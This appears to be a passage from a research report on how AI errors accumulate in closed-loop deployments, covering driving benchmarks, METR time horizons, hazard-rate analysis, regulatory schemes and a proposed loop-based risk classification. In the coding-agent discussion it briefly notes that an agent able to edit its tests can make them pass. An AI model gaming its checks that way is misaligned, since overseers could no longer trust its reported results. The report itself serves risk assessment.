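A test can reveal accumulation only if a system's mistakes can affect the rest of the test. Suppose the company tests its ledger agent on last year's books. It shows the agent each payment together with the accountant's entries up to that day, and compares the agent's entry with the accountant's. If the agent books a train ticket as furniture, the company counts one error and shows the agent the accountant's correct entry before the next payment. This measures the agent's error rate when all the earlier entries are correct. It doesn't show whether the agent would have found its wrong entry, copied it or used it in a report.

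A test on recorded inputs suits the invoice classifier, because its labels wouldn't have changed the later invoices anyway. In a closed-loop deployment, the system's outputs do affect its later inputs, and a test on recorded inputs removes that effect.

### Driving on recorded roads

Developers of self-driving cars have long compared open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the software plans a path from a recorded situation, but the recording continues as the human drove, regardless of that plan. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated car and must continue from wherever the car ends up. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, concludes that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover.

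*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares open-loop and closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely a plan matches the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score rates 15-second drives among simulated cars that react, and it penalises collisions, leaving the road and making no progress.

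| Planner | How it plans | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned from human driving | 82 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | Learned, using only the route and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| IDM | Simple rules more than 20 years old | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules, after simulating several options | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned long-range forecast | 84 | 92 |

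The learned planners predicted the human's path well but drove badly, and the rule-based ones did the reverse. In one scene, PDM-Open chose the same lane as the human, then extrapolated its own small errors until it left the road. IDM stayed on the road but chose a different lane from the human, which lowered its score in the open-loop test.

Feedback is only part of the explanation, since the open-loop test also penalised a good choice of lane. The open-loop score could also have little to do with how the car drove. PDM-Hybrid's learned part doubled that score from 42 to 84 without changing the driving, because it alters the plan only beyond the next two seconds and the simulated car acts only on the first two.

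Newer open-loop tests predict closed-loop driving better than older ones. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners tested both ways. Among seven planners, distance from the human's path hardly predicted the closed-loop score. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, checks whether each four-second plan avoids collisions, stays within road boundaries and makes progress. Its scores ranked eight planners almost as the closed-loop test did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed-loop driving, apparently because it drove so cautiously that it lost points for being slow.

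Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 report in which Waymo, the self-driving car company, found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures as models of one design grew. The relationship did not hold between designs. A developer could therefore calibrate an inexpensive test on recorded drives against live drives, but would have to recalibrate it after changing the design.

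But even a perfect ranking wouldn't measure accumulation, because the planners would stay in the same order if all their error rates tripled over a long drive. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models with good NAVSIM scores. On recorded frames, their plans completed 86% to 95% of turns at junctions. When the same models drove in three photorealistic simulators, they completed between 9% and 68%, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. *Lao Siji* (2026) also reports that, in a comparison of six planners, the one with the best open-loop score ranked no higher than third on any closed-loop benchmark.

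When one of the models, called garage, planned from positions on the human's drive, 2% to 3% of its plans inside a junction strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path. The share rose to 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving. This increase combines amplification with persistence, because a car that is already off the path will often plan to be off it two seconds later.

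Gao and colleagues then turned the car by 4 degrees as it entered a junction, which made three models fail between about a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect. They also reran 71 failed turns, rotating each plan to cancel the car's current heading error. This rescued 36 of them, while rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction rescued 3. The models had detected the bend and planned a turn, but they corrected small heading errors too weakly.

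The same models corrected such errors well on the approach to the junction. When the researchers started a car 3 degrees off course, the error had disappeared by 10 metres before the junction. An average recovery rate for the whole drive would have hidden the weakness at the junction, where recovery mattered most.

The results of closed-loop tests depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns a plan into steering, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, another 2026 survey. One model in the study by Gao and colleagues completed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another. Five of the models had each been trained or tested by their developers in one of the simulators, and they completed an average of 64% of turns there and 36% elsewhere. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) identifies another cause of poor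 closed-loop results. Imitation learning doesn't reward a model for the long-term results of its actions, so the model may drive badly even where it sees nothing unusual.

### What a time horizon measures

Tests of language model agents are usually closed-loop, since the agent works with files and programs that it changes itself. But most report only whether the agent succeeded in the end. To learn how mistakes accumulate from these results, researchers have looked at how success rates decline as tasks get longer.

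The best-known data come from METR. Its 50% *time horizon* is the length of task at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, and the agent itself is often several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Agents attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve to the results:

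chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Its longer tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. The time horizon therefore doesn't cover work like the invoice classifier's, where mistakes add up without causing further mistakes.

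In early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do most of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 version of the test suite took people eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

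METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who didn't consider any of them useful.

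The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated both to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve a model's horizon.

The shape of the curve, which matters for accumulation, also depends on how METR fits it. METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised its estimated success on very long tasks.

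### From a success curve to a hazard rate

A success curve resembles a survival curve in medicine, with failed runs in place of deaths. The *hazard rate* is the chance that a run that hasn't failed yet will fail in the next minute. If mistakes made further mistakes more likely, one might expect the hazard rate to rise during a task.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard rate fitted METR's first results reasonably well. LeCun's formula also assumes a constant error rate, but per token rather than per minute of human work. If the hazard rate is constant, the 50% horizon is a half-life, and the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long. METR had measured a ratio of about 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

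Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any of them fails the task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. The conclusion about recovery doesn't follow. The curve reflects only the mistakes that ruin a task, so a constant hazard rate is compatible with any amount of recovery. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of hours and never corrects one has the same hazard rate as an agent that makes a mistake in 10% of hours and corrects nine out of ten.

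In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which survival analysts often use. If h is again the 50% horizon, it can be written as

chance of success = 0.5^[(t/h)^k]

The hazard rate stays constant during a task if the shape k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, which persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). The models' values clustered around 0.6, and the value for people was about 0.37.

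The choice matters little near the 50% horizon but a great deal far from it. These are the predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| Hazard rate during a task | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 31 seconds | 1.5 hours | 20% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 9 minutes | 3.2 hours | 6% |
| Rising (k = 1.5) | 36 minutes | 4.7 hours | 0.4% |

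A company that needs 99% reliability could therefore trust the agent with nine-minute tasks if the hazard rate is constant, but only with half-minute tasks if the rate falls with a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6. The falling rate predicts a higher chance of success only for very long tasks. Ord notes that METR's own curve, which also has a falling hazard rate, fits about as well as the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that such horizons are deeply uncertain. According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon directly would take many more very short tasks.

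The hazard rate curve compares different tasks rather than following an agent through a single task, so a falling rate doesn't show that agents become safer as they get further into a task.

### Easy and hard tasks

Suppose a test suite has many tasks at each length, and an agent's results are as follows.

| Length of task | Tasks completed | Apparent hazard rate for the last hour |
|---|---|---|
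| 1 hour | 60% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 45% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 37.8% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 33.2% | 12% |

The last column is the fall in success from one length to the next, as a share of the earlier success rate. For example, success falls from 60% to 45% in the second hour, and that 15-point drop is a quarter of 60%. The hazard rate seems to fall steeply.

The agent's hourly risk may really fall, perhaps because the first hour includes the difficult decisions. If all tasks are equally hard for the agent, its risk in each hour is exactly what the last column shows.

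But the hazard rate could also be constant in every task. Suppose half the tasks at each length are easy and half are hard, and the agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for a hard one. It completes 60% of one-hour tasks, the average of 90% and 30%. It completes 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 9% of hard ones, or 45% on average, and the other two rows are calculated the same way. The apparent hazard rate falls because almost all the successes on longer tasks are on easy ones.

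The hazard rate could even rise within every task. Suppose each task has a breaking point, perhaps because the agent's context fills up, and the agent never fails before that point but always fails when it gets there. If the breaking point comes in the first hour for 40% of tasks, in the second for 15%, in the third for 7.2% and in the fourth for 4.6%, the results are again the same.

Ord warned of this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) models tasks whose hazard rates all have the same shape k, but some tasks are riskier than others. It proves that a success curve of METR's form with slope β can come from any k equal to or greater than β. If β is below 1, the hazard rate within tasks may therefore fall, stay constant or rise, however precisely METR measures the curve. Similarly, a Weibull fit with a shape of 0.6 shows only that k is at least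 0.6.

The proof also gives a simple check, which is the ratio of an agent's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon. If the ratio is below a quarter, all three explanations are possible. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was about a tenth. If the ratio is above a quarter and Zhao's model is right, the hazard rate within tasks must rise.

In practice, success rates differ widely between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5's average success rate was near 50%, but few individual tasks had a rate close to that. According to METR, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

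The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks, and found that tasks taking humans about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking about 2 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A hazard rate per human minute will seem to rise or fall wherever difficulty starts to increase faster or slower with human time, even if agents' mistakes have no effect on later steps.

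### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent on the same task several times. Zhao showed how to use these repeated runs to distinguish between the explanations, based on the probability that two runs of the same task both succeed.

If the hazard rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a similar two-hour task. If the rate rises during a run, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the two short runs are safer. If it falls, the long run is safer. The three explanations in the invented example gave identical results for single runs, but they give different results for this comparison.

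| Hazard rate within a task | Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed | Length at which a single run succeeds equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, all tasks alike | 36% | about 3.4 hours |
| Constant, easy and hard tasks | 45% | 2 hours |
| Rising, each task with a breaking point | 60% | 1 hour |

In Zhao's model, two runs of a task of length t both succeed as often as a single run of a task of length

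2^(1/k) × t

The multiple is exactly 2 if the hazard rate is constant, above 2 if it falls and below 2 if it rises. With k = 0.6, for example, the multiple would be 3.2.

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public data releases, which contain 170 and 228 tasks and share 155 of them. The multiple was 1.36 for GPT-5 in the second release (95% interval 1.17 to 1.76) and 1.48 for Claude Opus 4.6 (1.21 to 2.07). Both estimates point to a rising hazard rate, but the Claude Opus 4.6 result is also compatible with a constant rate.

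In the main analyses, no model had an interval entirely above 2, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that hazard rates fall within tasks. The next table covers models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes and counts those whose whole interval was below 2.

| Runs compared | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
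| All pairs, only tasks that people had actually completed under timed conditions | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row compares only runs that started at different times. Runs that start together may fail for a shared reason, such as an overloaded server, which makes their results agree more often than they should and the hazard rate seem to rise. This restriction leaves fewer tasks and models to compare.

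The third row shows how much the results for the second release depend on the source of the human times. METR's staff estimated the times for tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions. Without these tasks, none of the ten models shows a clear rise in hazard rate. Random errors in the human times would normally make such a rise harder to find, so they don't easily explain this difference, and Zhao leaves its cause open.

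The method also makes three assumptions that the data can't confirm. The first is that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If METR's eight-hour tasks were more alike in difficulty than its one-hour tasks, the comparison between lengths would be misleading. The other two are that the choice of which tasks to rerun didn't depend on how hard they were, and that METR's curve has the right form.

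An even more important assumption is that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a four-hour task. If it is not, a multiple below 2 does not show what happens during a run. It may only mean that a task which takes people twice as long is more than twice as risky for an agent from the start, for example because it needs an idea that the agent is unlikely to have. METR's data do not include the same task at two lengths, so they cannot distinguish this explanation from a buildup of mistakes.

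The repeated runs therefore weaken the case for a falling hazard rate more than they establish a rising one. The analysis also covers only models from early 2026 or before. A rising hazard rate would be consistent with compounding mistakes, but equally consistent with a growing context or a task whose hardest part comes last.

### Designs that can measure accumulation

To measure accumulation, researchers need to give the agent the same task and vary how much work it has already done. The company could do this with the last week of a month's books. In some runs, the ledger agent works from the beginning of the month and reaches the last week with its own entries uncorrected. In others, an accountant corrects the ledger and the agent's record of its work after the third week, before the agent continues. In a third set, the agent starts the last week with correct books and an empty context.

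All three sets contain the same final payments, so differences in task difficulty can't affect the comparison. Suppose the agent gets 5% of the last week's entries wrong with its own books, 3% with corrected books and 2% when it starts fresh. Its earlier mistakes then add 2 percentage points to its error rate, and the length of its context adds 1. Sinha and colleagues used the same logic when they gave models correct histories in the running sum.

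To measure amplification, the company should check whether each new entry is right given the balance the agent had, as Noorain and colleagues did with tool calls. It would still need to check the final balances, because a persistent mistake can be costly even if it causes no others.

Stopping the same task at several points gives a hazard rate without comparing different tasks. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave agents a version of the marshmallow test with 20 steps. At each step, an agent could claim a small reward or keep waiting for a larger one. Across more than 84,000 runs with eight families of models, about 6% claimed the small reward at the first step, and only about another 11% did so over the other 19 steps. The average hazard rate was therefore much higher at the first step than afterwards.

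Even this doesn't show that an individual agent becomes steadier with time. The runs combine different models and instructions, including instructions to act like a child, and the least patient combinations drop out first. This is the same problem as with easy and hard tasks, so researchers need many runs of one agent under one set of conditions. Claiming a reward early is also a choice and leaves no faulty work behind, so the experiment is more useful as a model for tests than as evidence about accumulated mistakes.

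The most direct way to measure accumulation is to insert errors deliberately. The company saves the agent's state on the fifth day, makes two copies and changes one entry in one of them. It lets both continue, and repeats the test with many entries and starting points. The share of changed entries that remain after 10, 50 and 200 steps shows how quickly the agent recovers and whether some mistakes become permanent. Any additional mistakes in the altered copies, compared with the unaltered ones, measure amplification.

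The test environment must respond as the real one would. If the real agent receives a bank statement every Friday, a test without one will underestimate how well it recovers from mistakes. If suppliers would normally complain about missing payments, the test needs simulated suppliers who complain after about the same delay.

Tests that insert errors can mislead if those errors differ from the agent's own. Gao and colleagues trained their driving model on situations where they had pushed the car off course at a junction. The model then handled 23 of 27 such pushes, while a version trained equally long without them handled 14. But it was no better at turns it drove without a push, and in one simulator it did clearly worse. Training on states the model had reached by itself had helped in all three simulators. A test using only pushes would have made the additional training look like a success.

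The company can reduce this risk by inserting real mistakes collected from earlier runs. It should include mistakes from runs that later succeeded, since those from failed runs are harder to correct than most. It should also insert plausible mistakes, which agents often overlook.

Such tests need more runs when errors within a run are correlated. If steps were independent, the company would need about 1,100 steps with the earlier mistakes and 1,100 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%. That is 11 runs of each kind, at 100 steps per run. But if errors within a run have a correlation of 0.05, 100 steps provide about as much information as 17 independent steps, and the company would need nearly 70 runs of each kind.

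## Classifying deployments by loop structure in a risk assessment

Before it deploys the invoice classifier and the ledger agent, the company has to decide how much testing and supervision each one needs. Under most published risk schemes, it would consider how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo the mistake, and how freely the system acts. Only a few schemes mention feedback loops, and none of these classifies deployments by their loops.

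### Loops in existing schemes

The EU AI Act's rule on feedback loops, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers only high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and mitigate any such loops that remain. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that disadvantages one group of applicants and is then retrained on its own output, which can amplify the bias.

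This duty would not clearly cover the ledger agent even if bookkeeping counted as high-risk. The agent's model stays the same all month, and its mistakes return through the ledger and its notes. A lawyer might argue that an agent that keeps notes continues to learn, but Article 15 doesn't define learning. A broader clause requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those from interaction with people or other systems. Developers must also declare how accurate their systems are, but a single figure that is correct for the first step of an agent's run could be badly wrong for the hundredth.

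These rules don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date covers the part of the Act that contains Article 15. For AI embedded in regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028.

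*AI RMF Core* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework, has organisations record a system's task and type, such as classifier or recommender, and how people may use and oversee its output. They don't have to record whether the output returns as input, and the type doesn't reliably show this, since a classifier can have a loop too. Organisations are also meant to demonstrate performance under conditions similar to the deployment. This would help with loops if assessors took it literally and left a closed-loop system's own mistakes in place during the test.

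NIST is revising this framework, and its initiative on standards for agents is at an early stage, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Its separate profile for generative AI addresses one feedback channel. One action, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MS-2.11-005 Assess the proportion of synthetic to non-synthetic training data*, is to check how much of the training data is AI-generated, to reduce the risk of model collapse. An assessor also needs to know whether the developers kept the original data, because experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that this matters a great deal.

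The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, comes closer to a general treatment of loops. It lists feedback loops as an example of system complexity, one of five factors that make a risk more likely. It also warns that a mistake can spread and grow over later steps, as when an agent invents an inventory figure and later steps order far too much stock. Some of its other factors describe parts of a loop. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database can't put a mistake into it. The framework also lists persistent memory among the factors, but because it can store sensitive data, not because it can preserve mistakes.

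IMDA illustrates complexity by contrasting a single agent that follows a fixed sequence with several agents that hand work to one another. The ledger agent would look simple by this standard, but it could accumulate mistakes for a month in a ledger that no other agent touches.

The framework also describes four levels of human involvement, citing autonomy levels published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They range from the lowest level of autonomy, where a person approves every action, to the highest, where people only observe and perhaps audit the results later. These levels describe supervision and have little to do with loops. The invoice classifier would probably be at the highest level, because nobody approves individual labels, and the ledger agent would be one level lower if a person approved large payments, so a company that looked only at autonomy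 would worry more about the classifier.

A case study in the framework shows that a scheme can work well without using loop structure as a criterion. Dayos, a business automation company, scored each type of IT support ticket by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review the work. Its agent handles the safest 60% of tickets, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

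Among the actions that need approval, Dayos included updates to the chart of accounts, the list of categories under which a company books its payments. This is sensible in a closed loop, because a faulty category would affect every later entry that uses it. But classifying actions by whether they can be reversed won't always identify the ones whose errors spread this way. Anyone can reverse a wrong ledger entry in seconds once they know it is wrong, but by then the agent may have copied it many times.

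Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends more automated monitoring when stakes are high, when actions are irreversible and when an agent's design gives it more freedom. Memory that lasts across sessions is one such design feature, because it makes subtle or cascading failures more likely. An assessor using these factors would examine the ledger agent's memory but might overlook the ledger, which can carry the same mistakes.

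### A precedent from industrial safety

Engineers who build safety systems for factories and refineries already choose their reliability measure according to how a system is used. Under the international standard IEC 61508, they classify each safety function by how often it has to act. As Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain, a low-demand function has to act less than once a year and a high-demand function more often, while a continuous function is always at work as part of normal operation. An airbag, a brake and power steering are rough everyday equivalents. Until a demand occurs, a demand-mode function has no influence on the equipment it protects, according to Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*

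Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, describe the corresponding measures in IEC 61511, a related standard. Engineers rate a low-demand function by its chance of failing when it has to act, and a continuous function by its dangerous failures per hour. For high-demand functions, the standard permits either measure but doesn't explain how to choose. If there is no other protection, the two measures lead to the same quantity in different ways:

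hazards per year = demands per year × chance of failure per demand

hazards per year = failures per hour × hours per year

One example is a valve that must open when gas pressure gets too high, with a mechanical backup. If the pressure reaches the limit twice a year, the valve may fail at most once in 200 demands. If it reaches the limit 20 times a year, the valve may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, and engineers would have to test it 36 times a year instead of about four. The same valve requires stronger evidence of reliability when it is needed more often.

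The demand modes show how a classification of loops could work, although they don't themselves depend on whether a system's outputs return to it. An error rate per invoice, which is like a failure rate per demand, is enough for the invoice classifier. For the ledger agent, the company also needs to know how long the books stay wrong after a mistake.

Test frequency also has a counterpart in AI deployments. IEC's *mode of operation (SIL)* includes an older criterion, under which a function counts as low-demand only if demands come at most twice as often as tests. Lundteigen and colleagues call this criterion outdated, partly because a successful response to a real demand can serve as a test. This makes sense for a valve, since operators can see whether it opened. Ordinary use doesn't test a ledger entry in this way, because the agent can read a wrong entry 50 times without any visible failure.

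### Five questions about a deployment

The following classification is a proposal based on the evidence about when mistakes persist, spread and disappear. No regulator or standards body has adopted or tested it. An assessor would ask five questions in order:

1. Does any output return as input, by which channel, and how soon?
2. Does a mistake persist in what the system uses later?
3. Does one mistake raise the chance of others?
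4. What independent check is there, and how often does it happen?
5. Can the company undo the effects?

If no output returns, the assessor can skip the questions about persistence and amplification, but still has to consider checks and lasting harm.

To find the channels, the assessor can adapt taint tracing, a security method that IMDA recommends. Security teams use it to map all the workflows through which untrusted data could move. The assessor would treat the system's own outputs as the untrusted data and mark every place where the system could read them again. The map should include people as well as software.

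How soon an output returns to the system as input determines how quickly a check has to work. An agent may reread its own context within seconds and a ledger entry the next day, while suppliers may take weeks to react and retraining may take months. A weekly check can therefore stop a mistake from reaching the training data, but not from reaching the next day's entries.

A risk assessment needs to consider persistence and amplification separately because they have different remedies. A wrong total in a ledger needs correcting, while a model that makes more errors after reading its own errors may need a shorter context or different training. Assessors can measure both effects by running copies of the agent with and without an inserted error and comparing the results.

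A check may be independent for some mistakes and useless for others. The bank statement shows that the ledger agent paid a supplier twice, but not that it booked a train ticket as furniture, because the balance is right either way. The assessor should list the kinds of mistake that each check can detect. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, comparing the agents' beliefs with the state of their environment would have addressed 43% of the faults, and fixing the task's requirements at the start would have addressed 67%. These figures are a language model's judgments from the records, but they suggest that neither check can replace the other.

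An assessor judging whether the company can undo an action has to consider the action's consequences outside the company's systems, because deleting the record of a contract, for example, doesn't cancel the contract. IMDA points out that an action may be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or sale.

### Four classes and the evidence for each

The answers lead to four classes.

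| Class | What puts a deployment in it | Evidence required | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | No output returns as input | A map of all data flows, and a random sample of cases spread over time | Mistakes per 1,000 cases |
| Corrected loop | Outputs return, but an independent check reliably leads to correction | Tests with inserted errors that resemble real ones | Share of mistakes never corrected, and time until correction for the rest |
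| Resettable loop | Outputs return without reliable correction, but the company can restore a correct state | Runs as long as the interval between resets, and a rehearsed reset | Mistakes between resets |
| Lasting loop | Outputs return without reliable correction, and some effects remain after a reset | Tests of a check that comes before each lasting action, and full-length runs | Chance of a lasting mistake per run |

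For deployments with independent inputs, the sample has to cover a long period because mistakes with a shared cause can be rare for months and then become frequent. For the other classes, sampling single steps isn't enough because it doesn't show what happens after a mistake.

One deployment can perform several kinds of action, and the assessor should classify each kind separately. The strictest class then applies to the whole deployment, unless the company can separate the riskier actions from the rest. A ledger agent that drafts payments for a person to send is a different deployment from one that sends them itself.

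The company has to define "reliable" with a number. In the two-state model, a long run contains about 1/(e + r) times as many mistakes as independent cases would. If the company can tolerate twice as many at e = 0.01, it needs a recovery rate of about 0.5. But real agents correct some mistakes almost at once and never correct others, so the company also has to limit the share that are never corrected. An agent with a 1% error rate makes about ten mistakes in 1,000 steps. If one mistake in 100 is never corrected, the run has about a 90% chance of ending with none of these permanent mistakes.

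To show that the share of errors left uncorrected is below 1%, the company could insert 300 errors and check whether the agent and its checks correct every one. A deployment that misses 1% of errors would correct all 300 with a probability of only 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the company inserted only 60 errors, correcting all of them would show only that the share is probably below 5%. The errors must also be varied, because 300 copies of the same easy mistake would provide little more evidence than one.

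An agent's own attention would not currently meet this standard, since the computer-use agents that Duan and colleagues studied left many errors uncorrected. In practice, a deployment will belong to the corrected class because of an outside check that the agent can't ignore, such as a compiler or a bank statement.

Whatever class a deployment is in, the assessor should add a flag if its outputs might slowly affect its later inputs through the outside world. Such loops are easy to suspect but hard to rule out, so treating every suspected loop as closed would leave almost no deployments in the first class. With the flag, the assessor should record the possible route, the time it would take and a measurement that would reveal the loop. If the company suspects that its spending reports change which invoices arrive, it could withhold the category totals from a few randomly chosen departments and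 compare their later invoices with those of the other departments.

### What a reset is worth

A company that can't make an agent correct its mistakes can still limit how long they last by restoring the books to a state an accountant has verified and letting the agent continue from there. The two-state model shows the effect over 1,000 steps if the agent goes off-track with probability 0.01 per step and never recovers by itself.

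| Reset to a correct state | Expected mistakes | Expected times the run goes off-track |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 901 | 1.0 |
| Every 100 steps | 372 | 6.3 |
| Every 50 steps | 218 | 7.9 |
| Every 20 steps | 99 | 9.1 |
| Every 10 steps | 53 | 9.6 |

When resets are frequent, the expected number of mistakes is close to eN(L + 1)/2, where N is the length of the run and L is the number of steps between resets. Halving L therefore roughly halves the number of mistakes. A reset every 20 steps is almost as good as a recovery rate of 0.1, which would give 90 mistakes, even though resets don't make the agent any better at noticing or repairing mistakes.

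The last column shows why resets don't suit every kind of action. An agent can go off-track again after each reset. If it sent one payment to the wrong supplier each time it did, resetting it every 20 steps would increase the number of wrong payments from about one to about nine. The books would be correct more often, but the resets wouldn't recover the money.

Restoring an agent can also cause payments to go out twice. Wang and colleagues note that a restored agent can repeat actions it had already carried out. Ordinary software avoids this by giving each request an identifier, so the recipient can ignore duplicates. But an agent generates its request again, perhaps in a different form, so an identifier derived from the original request may no longer match. The company could reduce this risk by having the payment software assign one identifier to each bill and refuse to pay it twice.

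The figures in the table assume that every reset reaches a correct state, which is harder than restoring a file. In 85 of the 95 failed runs, the wrong state had spread across at least two parts of the system, such as the agents' plans, their messages to one another and their files. Resetting only one part can therefore leave the mistake in another.

Many faults would also have survived a complete restore of the agents' state, because they lay in a plan or task description that the agents would have used again. Suppose resets permanently remove 37% of faults, the share that a restore would have fixed in that study, and never remove the rest. With a reset every 20 steps, the model then predicts about 844 mistakes instead of 99, hardly fewer than the 901 without resets. A company that relies on resets therefore has to verify the agent's instructions as well as its data.

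### Four deployments classified

The table applies the five questions to four deployments. The last is a hiring model that ranks applicants. Its developers retrain it on the results of its recommendations.

| Deployment | How outputs return | Independent check | What a reset can't undo | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice classifier | Perhaps through spending decisions, over months | A clerk's random sample | Decisions based on wrong labels | Independent inputs, with a flag |
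| Coding agent with tests | Through code and context, within seconds | Tests after every change | Nothing, if it can't release code | Corrected or resettable, depending on the tests |
| Ledger agent | Through context, notes and the ledger, within seconds to weeks | A weekly bank statement | Payments and published reports | Lasting |
| Retrained hiring model | Through training data, over months | Interviews with randomly chosen applicants | Rejections | Lasting |

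The invoice classifier stays in the first class only while its training data don't depend on its labels. If engineers started retraining it on the invoices it flagged, the company could probably treat the new deployment as resettable, since it could keep the old model and a random sample of correctly labelled invoices.

The coding agent's class depends on which faults the tests detect. The company can measure this by inserting faults into a working program and counting how many make a test fail, a procedure called mutation testing. Tests that the agent wrote may reflect its misunderstanding of the task, and an agent that can edit the tests can make them pass. If the tests miss one fault in ten, the agent belongs in the resettable class, because a tenth of its faults could remain in the code that it builds on. The company can still use the agent, because developers can return to any earlier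 version of the program, provided that the agent works on a separate copy and a person reviews the code before release. An agent that can change a live customer database belongs in the lasting class, however good the tests are.

The ledger agent shows why an assessor should classify each type of action separately. Its payments put it in the lasting class, because the bank statement arrives after the money has left. If the company removes the agent's permission to send payments and has a person check each payment against the original bill, the agent's remaining mistakes are in the books. The bank statement helps correct wrong amounts, but wrong categories have no independent check until an accountant reads the entries. The company can reset the books until it publishes its accounts, so the restricted agent is in the resettable class.

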